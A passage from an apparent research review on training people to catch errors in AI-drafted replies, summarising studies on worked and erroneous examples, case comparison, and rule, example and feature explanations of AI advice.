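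Lichtenberger, Kokkonen and Schalk (2024), in *Learning with multiple external representations in physics*, taught Faraday's law of electromagnetic induction to 187 upper secondary school students. Some moved from magnets and coils to diagrams of field lines and then to equations, while others saw all of these together. The two groups did equally well, to within half a standard deviation. Lichtenberger and colleagues also describe two earlier physics studies that compared starting with the concrete version and starting with the abstract one. The two orders worked equally well in one study, and starting with the abstract version worked better in the other. One explanation is that beginners watching an experiment often don't know what to look at. Likewise, a new employee might miss the postage error in a draft about Norway unless someone has already told her that the system gets foreign postage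 wrong.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Concrete-Representational-Abstract Math Approach* (2025) combines 30 single-case studies of a closely related teaching method. Its result looks far more favourable, with an effect of 0.997 on a scale that ends at 1. But the studies compared each pupil's work before and during the teaching, so they show that the pupils improved but not that they would have improved less with symbols alone.

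### When detail gets in the way

The original cups misled learners because their details suggested false answers. A similar picture with an empty cup taught the group better than the symbols did. The amount of detail in an example therefore seems to matter less than whether the detail points towards the principle. In the draft about Norway, the foreign address helps explain why the postage is wrong, but the boots are irrelevant. A training example that emphasized the boots would repeat the mistake of the full cup.

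Irrelevant detail can also do some harm. In *Children's acquisition of fraction knowledge from concrete versus generic instantiations*, Kaminski and Sloutsky (2012) taught fractions to 64 first-graders using either purple and orange flowers or black and white circles. The children who learned with circles scored 92% on the lesson, while those who learned with flowers scored 81%. The circle group also did better on an immediate test of applying fractions to new objects, such as cars, fish and cupcakes. These objects are hardly more like plain circles than like flowers, so Jones's objection has less force here. After two weeks, the difference in transfer was no longer reliable.

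Concrete detail seems to do little harm in ordinary courses. In *The Cognitive Costs of Context* (Day, Motz and Goldstone, 2015), 1,066 psychology students learned about means, medians and modes as homework. Some read a dramatic story, addressed directly to them, about a fight over how to summarise a class's marks, and others read a neutral introduction. In an exam at least two weeks later, each student answered two questions on the topic they had practised with and two on a different one. On the different topic, students who had read the story gained 0.31 of a question since the pretest, and the others gained 0.40. The story made no reliable difference on the practised topic, and using realistic photographs instead of dots had no reliable effect on transfer.

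Some people are better at ignoring irrelevant detail. Day and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which realistic pictures of ants impaired transfer, especially among weaker learners. In Scientific American's *In Abstract*, the psychologist Keith Holyoak says of the 2008 study that good problem solvers are better at ignoring superficial details.

People who learn a general formula alongside an example can still depend on that example. In *Approaches to Foster Transfer of Formal Principles*, Schalk, Saalbach and Stern (2016) taught propositional logic in several ways and found that a formula with one concrete example was surprisingly unsuccessful. They cite earlier work in which people used the example to interpret the formula, which would tie the formula to that example. Students did better when they compared two examples side by side.

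### From transfer scores to catching errors

A student who answers 76% of the questions in the children's game correctly has not judged anyone else's answers, so she has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. To estimate them, suppose an AI system plays the game, and she checks each move by working out the answer herself and flagging any difference. Suppose also that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to choose either of the two wrong objects.

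If a student flags every move that differs from her own answer, and she scores 76%, she will flag the 24% of the AI's correct moves that she gets wrong herself. She will also flag 88% of its wrong moves, made up of the 76% where she knows the answer and half of the other 24%, where her mistake differs from the AI's. That gives a d′ of about 1.9. A student who scores 44% would flag 56% of correct moves and 72% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.4. If the 2008 gap between the two groups carried over to checking in this way, it would be very large.

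This works only if the reviewer redoes the whole task, which the shop wanted to avoid. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may also work out her own less carefully, and none of these experiments gave students an answer to approve.

The scores on the children's game also measure knowledge of what correct work looks like, in a task where the rules determine every answer, as they did for the invented animals. A lesson about a failure pattern succeeds if the employee looks up the postage at the right moment, which those scores don't measure.

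Just before the transfer test, the experimenters also told the students that the rules they had learned would apply. Even with that hint, many of the cup learners in 2005 saw no connection. The employee gets no such hint when the draft about the lamp arrives, so she may well be less likely than the students to use what she learned from the boots.

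## Learning experiments on worked, incorrect and compared examples

A worked example shows a student a problem and every step of its solution. The student starts from a finished answer, as does an employee reviewing an AI draft, but can normally trust that answer, while the draft may be wrong. Some researchers have put mistakes into worked examples, and their experiments are the closest that classroom research comes to checking AI output.

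### Learning from finished solutions

Research on worked examples goes back to the algebra experiments that John Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985. Some students studied a solved equation and then solved a similar one, while others had to solve both. For example, a worked example of finding *a* when c(a + b) = f might show dividing by c to get a + b = f/c, then subtracting b to get a = f/c − b. The students who studied examples finished the lesson sooner and later solved similar equations faster and with fewer errors, but they had no advantage on equations with a different structure.

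The usual explanation is cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed over the following years. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once. A beginner solving the equation has to keep track of the goal, her progress, and the moves she could try next. That leaves little attention for the pattern she is supposed to learn, which is to undo the multiplication before the addition. If she reads the solution instead, she can give that pattern her full attention.

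*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average advantage of 0.48 standard deviations for worked examples. At that size, the average student who had worked examples would outscore about 68% of the students who hadn't. Sometimes worked examples only save time. *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2015) describes a classroom experiment in which students learned equally well from worked examples, incorrect examples, tutored problems and untutored problems, but worked examples took much less time.

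This research suggests that a new employee at the shop should start with ten drafts in which someone has already marked and explained the errors, rather than ten that she has to check herself. It can't show whether the marked drafts would teach her more than a written rule, because the experiments compare studying solutions with producing them, and students in both groups usually get the same rules first.

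The advantage of worked examples also depends on the learner's experience. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to program relay circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but as they gained experience the advantage faded and then reversed. Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect in a 2003 review. In their view, this happens because people who already know a method have to match the written steps to what they would have done anyway, which takes effort and teaches them nothing.

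The shop could therefore start with marked drafts and move on to unmarked ones. However, an experienced employee may know the returns policy by heart without knowing anything about how the AI system fails. An explanation of the postage rules would bore her, but she might still benefit from seeing where the system gets them wrong.

### Putting mistakes into examples

An incorrect example, which researchers often call an erroneous example, is a worked example with at least one wrong step. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes one theory of why it might help. A student who tries to justify a wrong step gets stuck, which makes her think about what she knows. A correct solution is easier to read without thinking. But some teachers worry that students will pick up the mistakes, and cognitive load theory suggests that a beginner may struggle to keep a wrong method and a right one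 in mind together.

Studying incorrect examples has a small average benefit over studying correct ones or solving problems. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*. They found an advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, which would put the average student who studied mistakes ahead of about 55% of those who did not. The advantage was larger when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

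Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples had larger effects in studies that used only correct ones. They also found smaller effects where students had to explain the examples, which seems to contradict Alemdag and colleagues. Both findings could be right, because a student can follow a correct solution without any prompting but learns little from a wrong step until she understands what is wrong with it. But both analyses compare studies that differed in many other ways, so the prompts may not have caused the difference.

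### Finding the error or being shown it

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) tested whether it matters if students have to find errors themselves. Students learned to solve probability problems from correct solutions only, from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, or from the same mixture with the errors highlighted. Some students in each condition also had to write explanations, which made six groups.

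Students with good prior knowledge did better on unfamiliar problems after studying a mix of correct and incorrect solutions, while those with little did better after studying only correct ones. According to LearnLab's *Corrective self-explanation*, weaker learners had trouble detecting and explaining an error unless the wrong step was highlighted. When Große and Renkl asked students to think aloud, they found that incorrect solutions led to some useful new kinds of explanation, but that students less often connected a step to the principle behind it.

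In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) gave learners more help while teaching decimals to 208 middle-school students. As Sumeracki explains in *Learning Math from Errors*, one group worked through 24 wrong solutions, supposedly by another student, and solved 12 problems of their own. One item asked for the next two numbers after 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the imaginary student had answered 0.12 and 0.16. Students typed in the right answers (1.2 and 1.6), then chose an explanation of the mistake from a list. Here, the mistake was treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. The comparison group solved all 36 problems and answered questions about the solutions. Both groups got feedback.

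The groups did equally well on a test right after the lessons. A week later, the students who had corrected mistakes scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, and students with low and high prior knowledge both benefited. The students who corrected mistakes had enjoyed the lessons less, so a shop that chose its training by how much employees liked it might choose the less effective version.

Adams and colleagues also asked students whether their own test answers were correct, which is close to error detection. Those who had corrected mistakes judged their answers 0.49 standard deviations more accurately. Some of this gain might come from better mathematics. A student who assumes all her answers are right will judge them more accurately once she gets more of them right, even if she is no better at telling which ones are wrong.

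The students also knew that every solution by the imaginary student was wrong, so they had to work out what the mistake was but never had to decide whether there was one. In its plan for the project, IES, the research institute of the US Department of Education, describes a more relevant test in which students would see worked examples and decide whether each was correct. That test can measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

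Another way to help students see an error is to put the correct solution next to it. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, Durkin (2009) tested this with 74 fourth- and fifth-graders learning about the size of decimals. Some compared a correct example with an incorrect one, and others compared two correct examples. Those who saw incorrect examples learned the correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. They also talked about correct concepts more often while working. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published the findings as an article in 2012.

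A larger experiment did not confirm the earlier results. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), Durkin assigned 342 children to compare correct and incorrect examples side by side, to study them one after the other, or to study only correct ones. The children worked in pairs for about two hours. Overall, the three groups did equally well. Children who started with few misconceptions learned procedures better from studying correct and incorrect examples one after the other than from comparing them side by side. After the lessons, about 36% of the children were still highly confident when they made errors. This experiment deserves more weight than the earlier one because it included more than four times as many children.

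### Who learns from mistakes

Große and Renkl's results suggest that beginners should avoid incorrect examples, but other researchers have found the reverse. Barbieri and Silla (2023) discuss an algebra experiment from *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (Barbieri and Booth, 2016), in which incorrect examples most helped students with little prior knowledge. Many students dropped out of that experiment, which makes its result less certain.

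The results may differ because the studies gave students different amounts of guidance. Students in the decimal lessons knew that each solution was wrong, chose from a list of explanations and got feedback. Große and Renkl left more of the work to students, especially when they did not highlight the errors. Students' existing misconceptions may also matter. A child who believes that 0.12 follows 0.8 can learn more from seeing someone else make that mistake than a child who never believed it.

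Other evidence also suggests that guidance helps people learn from incorrect examples. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reviewed 40 studies. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, they found that the benefits of such examples depend strongly on prompts, feedback, prior knowledge and the difficulty of the task. In *Learning from errors?*, medical students in China learned statistics from incorrect examples. Those trained to explain the errors did better on an immediate test and a later one, and only the untrained students' scores fell between the two. But guidance does not guarantee a benefit. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* reports that undergraduates learned no more when a fraction tutor added incorrect examples to its problems.

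A new employee would therefore probably learn more from the Norwegian draft if someone underlined "free returns" and explained why it was wrong. Later she would also need to practice on unmarked drafts, because nobody will underline the errors in her daily work.

### Detecting errors as a skill

Education researchers mostly treat finding an error as a step towards learning a subject, whereas finding errors is the purpose of training an overseer. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, studied 128 students who read program code with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. They looked at how accurately the students detected and corrected errors because they expected this to explain how much the students learned.

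In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students thought aloud while they looked for logical errors in written solutions. Most of the high-ability students read the question and then tried to write their own solution. Most of the average students went straight to the given solution and were easily misled by it.

The students chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that solving the problem first makes people better at finding errors. Able students may solve it first because they can. But the shop could easily try the approach by having the employee read the customer's question and decide who should pay the postage before she looks at the draft. This takes far less time than writing the whole reply, because she redoes only the part the system often gets wrong.

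### Comparing two cases

One example may teach little even when it comes with a rule. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1983) had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Gick and Holyoak then asked them how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when a ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

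Many people did not use the story, and stating the general principle alongside it did not help. People who had described how two such stories were alike were more likely to solve the tumour problem. Stating the principle also helped when there were two stories. This pattern fits Schalk and colleagues' result with logic, where a formula and one concrete example worked poorly.

Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson (2003) studied comparison in lessons on negotiation. One strategy they taught was the contingent contract, in which two sides who disagree about the future agree on terms that depend on what happens. In one experiment, everyone read the same two cases, and people who compared them learned the strategy much better than people who studied them separately. In another, people who got more help with the comparison were more likely to use the strategy when they negotiated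 face to face. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers (1999), management students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as those who considered each case separately.

This matters for the shop because both groups had the same examples. If the employee reads about the boots from Norway on Monday and the lamp from Japan on Thursday, she may remember two unrelated mistakes. She is more likely to notice that both orders came from abroad if she reads about them together and has to say what they have in common. Like her, the negotiators had to recognise for themselves when the strategy applied, but they were looking for a good deal, while she would be looking for a fault in a reply that may read well.

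Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford (1998) studied when a teacher should state the principle by teaching college students about memory research. Some students looked for patterns in the results of contrasting experiments and then heard a lecture explaining the results. Others summarised a text about the same research before the lecture, and a third group analysed the results twice but had no lecture. When the students predicted the outcome of a new experiment, those who had analysed the results and then heard the lecture did best. Schwartz and Bransford argue that working on the cases first prepares people to understand the explanation.

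Students who only analysed the results did worse, so the lecture added something to the cases. The cases also prepared students for the lecture better than a summary did. The comparison did not include a lecture with no preparation, which would have been closer to giving the employee only a rule.

Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn found the same order effective when they combined 57 experiments on case comparison in 2013. People generally learned more from comparing cases than from studying them one at a time, and the benefit was larger when the teacher stated the principle afterwards. As with the other meta-analyses, the experiments may have differed in other ways besides the order.

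### Building a matched pair of drafts

The following drafts illustrate how the shop could use comparison to teach its employee about foreign postage. They do not come from an experiment.

| | Customer's question | AI draft | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | I live in Norway. Can I return the boots I bought last week? | Yes, you have 30 days, and return postage is free. | No |
| Draft 2 | I live in Norway. Can I return the boots I bought last week? | Yes, you have 30 days, and you pay the return postage. | Yes |
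| Draft 3 | I live near your shop. Can I return the boots I bought last week? | Yes, you have 30 days, and return postage is free. | Yes |

Drafts 1 and 2 are a matched pair of wrong and right outputs. To build the pair, a trainer takes a real failure and must change only the words that make it wrong, keeping details such as the greeting and tone the same. If the correct drafts were always longer, for example, the employee might learn to trust long replies.

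This pair shows her what the reply should have said, but at work she will never see a draft beside its corrected version. Drafts 1 and 3 may therefore teach her more about detecting errors. The two replies are identical, and only the customer's address makes one of them wrong. Comparing them can teach her that she has to read the question before judging the answer.

The trainer would ask her to explain the difference before telling her that the system often gets foreign postage wrong. She would then compare a second set of drafts, about the lamp from Japan, so she doesn't conclude that the problem is limited to boots or Norway. The second set should also include some correct foreign drafts, such as one that promises free returns on faulty boots.

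The shop could test whether the comparison is worth the time by training three groups of employees. One group would get the rule and these pairs, another the rule and the same drafts one at a time, and the third only the rule. A week later, all three would check the same unmarked drafts, including foreign orders for products not in the training.

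## Experiments comparing rule and example explanations of AI advice

The shop could print a rule or an example beside every draft instead of training its employee. Two research groups have compared the formats in roughly this way, one with advice about insulin and the other with advice about food, and their results differed.

### One insulin decision, explained two ways

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked Dutch adults without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious advice system recommended a dose based on circumstances such as the weather, sleep and planned exercise. Some participants also read why it had recommended that dose and not another. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves and illustrate the two formats with a cold day, roughly as follows.

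| Format | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Rule | It is below 10 °C, so the system advises a lower dose. Above 30 °C, it would have advised a normal dose. |
| Example | It is 8 °C, so the system advises a lower dose. Yesterday it was 7 °C, and the same advice turned out to be right. Two months ago, at 31 °C, the system advised a normal dose, which was also right. |

A patient who reads the rule learns which temperatures change the system's advice, while one who reads the example has to infer them and might think the change comes anywhere between 8 and 31 degrees. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore expected rules to help people understand the system better and so make better decisions. They expected examples to be more persuasive, because each one describes earlier advice that turned out well.

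The formats also differ in content. Only the example tells the patient that earlier advice was right, and it never includes advice that was wrong, so a system that errs often would look more reliable than it is. If examples made people more trusting, a rule with the same information added ("this has worked on similar days") might have done so too.

### Naming the reason without predicting the advice

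In the first experiment, 45 people saw rules, examples or no explanation. They went through 18 situations, each with three circumstances and the system's advice. Then they saw 30 new situations without advice, predicted what the system would recommend, and picked the circumstance they thought had decided the recommendation.

People who had seen rules picked the deciding factor more often than either of the other groups (p < .001), while people who had seen examples did no better than those with no explanation (p = .796). But the groups did not differ reliably in how well they predicted the advice (p = .264). Someone can remember that temperature decided the advice but forget the temperature at which it changes. Many participants reported trouble applying the explanations to new situations.

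The task may also have been too easy to show much of an effect. People without an explanation picked the right circumstance nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues also point out that inferring a system's limits from single cases takes time, so 18 situations may have been too few for the examples to work.

People who saw rules rated their own understanding higher than people who saw no explanation (p = .001). But across all participants, these ratings were uncorrelated with how well people predicted the advice (r = −.007). Research on confidence has also found this mismatch.

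### More agreement with both formats

A second experiment, with 45 other people, came closer to testing error detection. The system used some slightly wrong limits. For example, it called for a higher dose above 31 degrees when the correct limit was 26. Its advice was right in two-thirds of the situations. During the first 18 situations, participants learned after each decision whether they had chosen correctly, so they could discover when the system made mistakes. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice and, in two of the groups, its explanations.

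Rule and example explanations both made people follow the AI's advice more often than they did without an explanation (p = .049 for rules and p < .001 for examples), but neither reliably improved their decisions (p = .192).

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. But they report agreement for right and wrong advice together, so whether this is true depends on how accuracy changed. Suppose an explanation raised agreement by 10 percentage points, with two possible doses and advice that is right two-thirds of the time. If accuracy did not change, people accepted 7.5 points more of the correct advice and 15 points more of the wrong advice. If accuracy also rose by 10 points, all of the extra agreement was with correct advice.

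The experiment was too small to tell these possibilities apart. People given examples made the most correct decisions, and the format accounted for about 8% of the variation in accuracy, which researchers usually consider a medium-sized effect. But with 15 people in each group, the difference between two groups must be about one standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. Its result of p = .192 is therefore weak evidence that explanations make no difference to decisions.

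The comparison between the formats is just as uncertain. People followed the advice somewhat more with examples than with rules, but the p-value was just above .05 (p = .068). This does not show that the two formats are equally persuasive. The smaller p-value for examples than for rules also does not show that examples are more persuasive, because each p-value tests one format against giving no explanation.

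The researchers also report that the result for rules changed when they excluded one participant in the rule group, who had followed only a third of the advice. Keeping that participant would have lowered the group's average, so the effect of rules might have disappeared and the gap between rules and examples might have grown.

### Photographs of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, reported results separately for cases where the AI was wrong. Participants judged from photographs whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients in each of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each plate and was correct for 18 of them.

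The "inductive" explanation showed photographs of four other plates that the AI treated as similar, all on the same side of the fat limit as its recommendation. The "deductive" explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. This list is only loosely a general rule, although Buçinca and colleagues describe it as one. It covers a single plate, and the reader has to supply the general statement that, for instance, avocado and bacon are fatty. It partly resembles a feature explanation, which marks the parts of an input that influenced the output.

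The analysis included 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, each kind on 12 plates. Another 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 worked without the AI. Since there were only two possible answers, the published accuracy figures can be converted into hit rates and false-alarm rates.

| | Ingredient list | Four similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong (hit rate) | 48% | 63% |
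| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 19% | 22% |
| d′ | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The difference was reliable when the AI was wrong (p = .01) but not when it was right. People who saw similar plates also rejected slightly more correct recommendations, but this greater readiness to disagree explains only part of why they caught more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall accuracy. Only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, so a gain of 15 points on those and a loss of 3 points on the rest produced a net gain of 1.5 points.

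Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they ran an almost identical experiment, though they give no figures for the repeat. In the original, each person judged only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. The 19 people who saw no explanations judged 68% of the plates correctly overall, but the paper does not report how often they were right when the AI was wrong. So the similar plates may have helped people notice errors, or the ingredient lists may have made them less alert than they would have been with no explanation.

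Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists too demanding and accepted the recommendation to save effort. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check. In one of the wrong food recommendations, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who glanced from the churros to four pictures of fries could see the mistake. People would have had to compare each word with the photograph to catch it from a list of ingredients.

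The same researchers got a more mixed result in a smaller study, in which 11 people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while doing the task. Many said that similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw such plates. Some did not notice that the food differed from the four examples, and others thought it was close enough. This study is weaker evidence than the 65-person experiment because it had fewer participants and they talked as they worked. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would.

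### Errors that a reader can see

Examples seem to have helped people catch errors more with the food AI than with the insulin system. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is the kind of error. The simulated food AI misread photographs, and anyone who knows what churros look like could spot the mistake from its explanations. The insulin system had the correct temperature but applied the wrong limit to it. An explanation could describe that reasoning accurately and still give the patient no sign of the error.

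The shop's system could make both kinds of error. If it answers a question about returning boots from a page on boot sizes, showing the employee that page exposes the mistake. If it promises free returns to a customer in Norway because it did so for a customer in Leeds, the earlier reply looks sensible, and she would need to know that the policy differs between the two countries to catch the mistake.

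The examples also served different purposes. The insulin examples described earlier successes of the system. The food examples were plates with a known fat content, so they might have taught people about food as well as about the AI. People who worked without the AI were right only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so they had much to learn.

### Other direct comparisons

Few other experiments have compared rules with examples, and none is conclusive. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues had 13 students check how a system had sorted emails into four folders. The students spent 15 minutes with each of three types of explanation: the sorting rule, a list of keywords, and a similar email from the same folder. Afterwards, nearly all of them could predict where the rule and keyword versions of the system would put a new email,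 but only four could do so for the similar-email version.

The students understood more with rules, but their results were no better. With each kind of explanation, 71 to 72% of the emails were in the right folder after the students' corrections. The rules came from a different and more accurate sorting program (75% correct on the full set of emails, against 60% for the other), so the students had fewer errors to catch with rules. Across the three kinds of explanation, they correctly overruled the system on about 22% of emails and accepted a wrong folder on about another 22%. A folder counted as wrong if it differed from the original owner's choice, and Stumpf and colleagues suspect that the owner may have misfiled some emails.

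Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well 32 trained undergraduates could predict a model's output. Some read if-then rules, and others read a similar case together with a list of influential features. In one test, they saw how the model had classified a film review or a person's income and predicted whether a small change to the input would change the output. Similar cases improved their predictions by 9.5 points (p = .032) and rules by 5.7 points (p = .140). The 95% confidence intervals were about 1 to 18 points and −2 to 14 points, so either format could be better. In another test, the students studied 16 explained cases and then made predictions about new ones without looking back, and neither format reliably helped.

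In one review from the first test, the model classified "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. After "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other changes were made, the model classified the review as negative. The rule covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it could not help anyone predict the new classification. A student could easily have read it as a complete explanation of how the model classified reviews.

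More recent experiments tend to compare examples with feature explanations, and they also disagree about examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples helped people stay accurate when the AI was wrong, but *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) warns that good examples can mislead people into accepting bad advice.

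### Predicting a model and judging it

Hase and Bansal tested whether people could predict the model's answers, as van der Waa and colleagues did in their first experiment. Researchers often test explanations this way, assuming that people who understand a system will know when to distrust it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption by showing the same food photographs to 183 other people, who saw the true fat content and an explanation and had to guess the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients. The prediction task therefore showed no difference between two explanations that led to hit rates of 63% and 48% in the real task. Participants would have scored 75% by always guessing that the AI was right.

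A person can predict the insulin system's advice without being able to judge whether it is correct, because the system's limits can differ from the correct ones. For temperature alone, the system's limit was 31 degrees and the correct limit was 26.

| Temperature | System's advice | Correct advice | Is the system wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | No increase | No increase | No |
| 28 °C | No increase | Higher dose | Yes |
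| 33 °C | Higher dose | Higher dose | No |

A patient who has learned the system's limit can predict its advice on all three days, but she has no reason to doubt it at 28 degrees. A patient who knows only the correct limit will catch the error if she works out every dose herself. A patient who knows both limits only needs to check days between 26 and 31 degrees. Knowing how a model decides can therefore save an overseer a lot of work, but only if she also knows enough about the correct answers to tell where the model's answers will differ.

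Van der Waa and colleagues attribute their disappointing results mainly to both formats leaving out why temperature should affect the dose. Knowing why might help a patient remember the rule or recognise an absurd one. But she could not learn that the limit should be 26 degrees unless the explanation included medical knowledge that the system was not using.

Chen and colleagues proved that explanations of a model cannot reveal its errors without some knowledge of the task. They illustrate this with an alien who reads no human language and has to sort articles by topic, with help from an AI that highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the AI links this string of characters to sport, and so predict what the AI will do with the next article that contains it, but it cannot tell whether the link is a good one.

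People usually have some relevant knowledge of their own. According to Chen and colleagues, an explanation can prompt them to ask whether the model used relevant information and used it sensibly. If a system predicts that someone will reoffend because they are well educated, most people would suspect that it has the relationship backwards. Such suspicions can be wrong. A model trained to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels treated the word "Chicago" as an important clue. The word can be informative because people who invent a review tend to leave out more specific details, such as the street. A reader who rejected every verdict based on "Chicago" might have rejected many correct ones.

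Written reasons do not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised agreement with correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a reliable difference. These figures give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, of about 0.3 in both cases. Explanations made people somewhat more willing to accept advice, with little sign that they judged it better.

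### When seeing the rule makes errors harder to catch

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw the model's entire rule, a formula that gave a weight to features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its predicted prices. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain any difference.

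In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw a formula with only two features were best at guessing the model's predictions. But the last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who could not.

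Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the apartments. In a later experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and among these participants, those who saw the formula did almost as well as those who didn't. In another, people estimated the price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The shop could likewise mark drafts about unusual orders. The benefit of estimating first is another reason for its employee to settle the postage before she reads a draft.

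These experiments show that an explanation can make the same people better at prediction and worse at detecting errors, and they had far more participants than the insulin and food experiments. No group saw examples, so the experiments cannot show whether examples would have distracted people less.

### Predicting without knowing the rule

People can also learn to predict a system without being able to state its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain short stretch contained a peak or a dip. Colours marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a dip. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

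Of the 51 people shown colours that always marked the right stretch, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions. When Baer and colleagues asked these 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 described it correctly, nine described a wrong one and two named none. Some of the other 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes that went with each class, much as people sort new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Others may have known the rule but found an abstract pattern in a wavy line hard to put into words.

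An unspoken feel for the system may not be enough for an overseer to catch its errors. An employee who senses what the system will write about a foreign order may not be surprised by a draft that wrongly promises free returns, because she expected it. To find the fault, she has to compare the system's habit with the shop's policy, which is easier if she can state both. The experiment could not test this because the simulated AI was never wrong. Baer and colleagues suggest that a future study should vary separately whether the AI is right and whether the explanation describes it faithfully. Such a study could show whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation describes it accurately.

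### Adding the model's record to its explanation

Chen and colleagues recommend that designers include information about the correct answers or the model's errors in explanations. In their example, designers might add a note beside the highlighted word "Chicago" stating that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on this word. A reader can use that figure without knowing anything about fake reviews, but someone must first calculate it by comparing the model's output with correct answers on a set of past cases.

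Participants in the insulin experiment read about how the system decides, and the examples described times when it had been right. They had to work out its weak spots from 18 rounds of feedback. The researchers could have told them about the system's errors in either format. A rule might have been "the advice is often wrong between 26 and 31 degrees", and an example might have been a day at 28 degrees when a patient followed the advice and took too little insulin.

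## Experiments comparing examples or rules with feature explanations

Researchers who study explanations of AI advice have mostly tested feature explanations. A feature explanation shown beside the draft about Norway might shade "return" and "boots" as the most influential words in the customer's question and leave "Norway" unshaded. An employee who noticed this could suspect that the system had ignored the address. Several experiments have compared feature explanations with examples, with conflicting results about which does more to stop people from accepting wrong advice.

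### Examples with the true answers attached

Valerie Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested 26 people, most of whom often worked with machine learning. Half of them judged from a census profile whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 again with a model's predictions while thinking aloud. The model was wrong on six of the 16 because the researchers included extra errors. (On ordinary cases, the two models were right 81% and 75% of the time.)

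Participants saw feature explanations for eight cases, either as a bar chart of weights or as coloured words in the biography. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar people from the model's training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The paper's counts give these shares of correct answers:

| | Alone | With feature explanations | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
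| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Biographies, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |
| Biographies, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |

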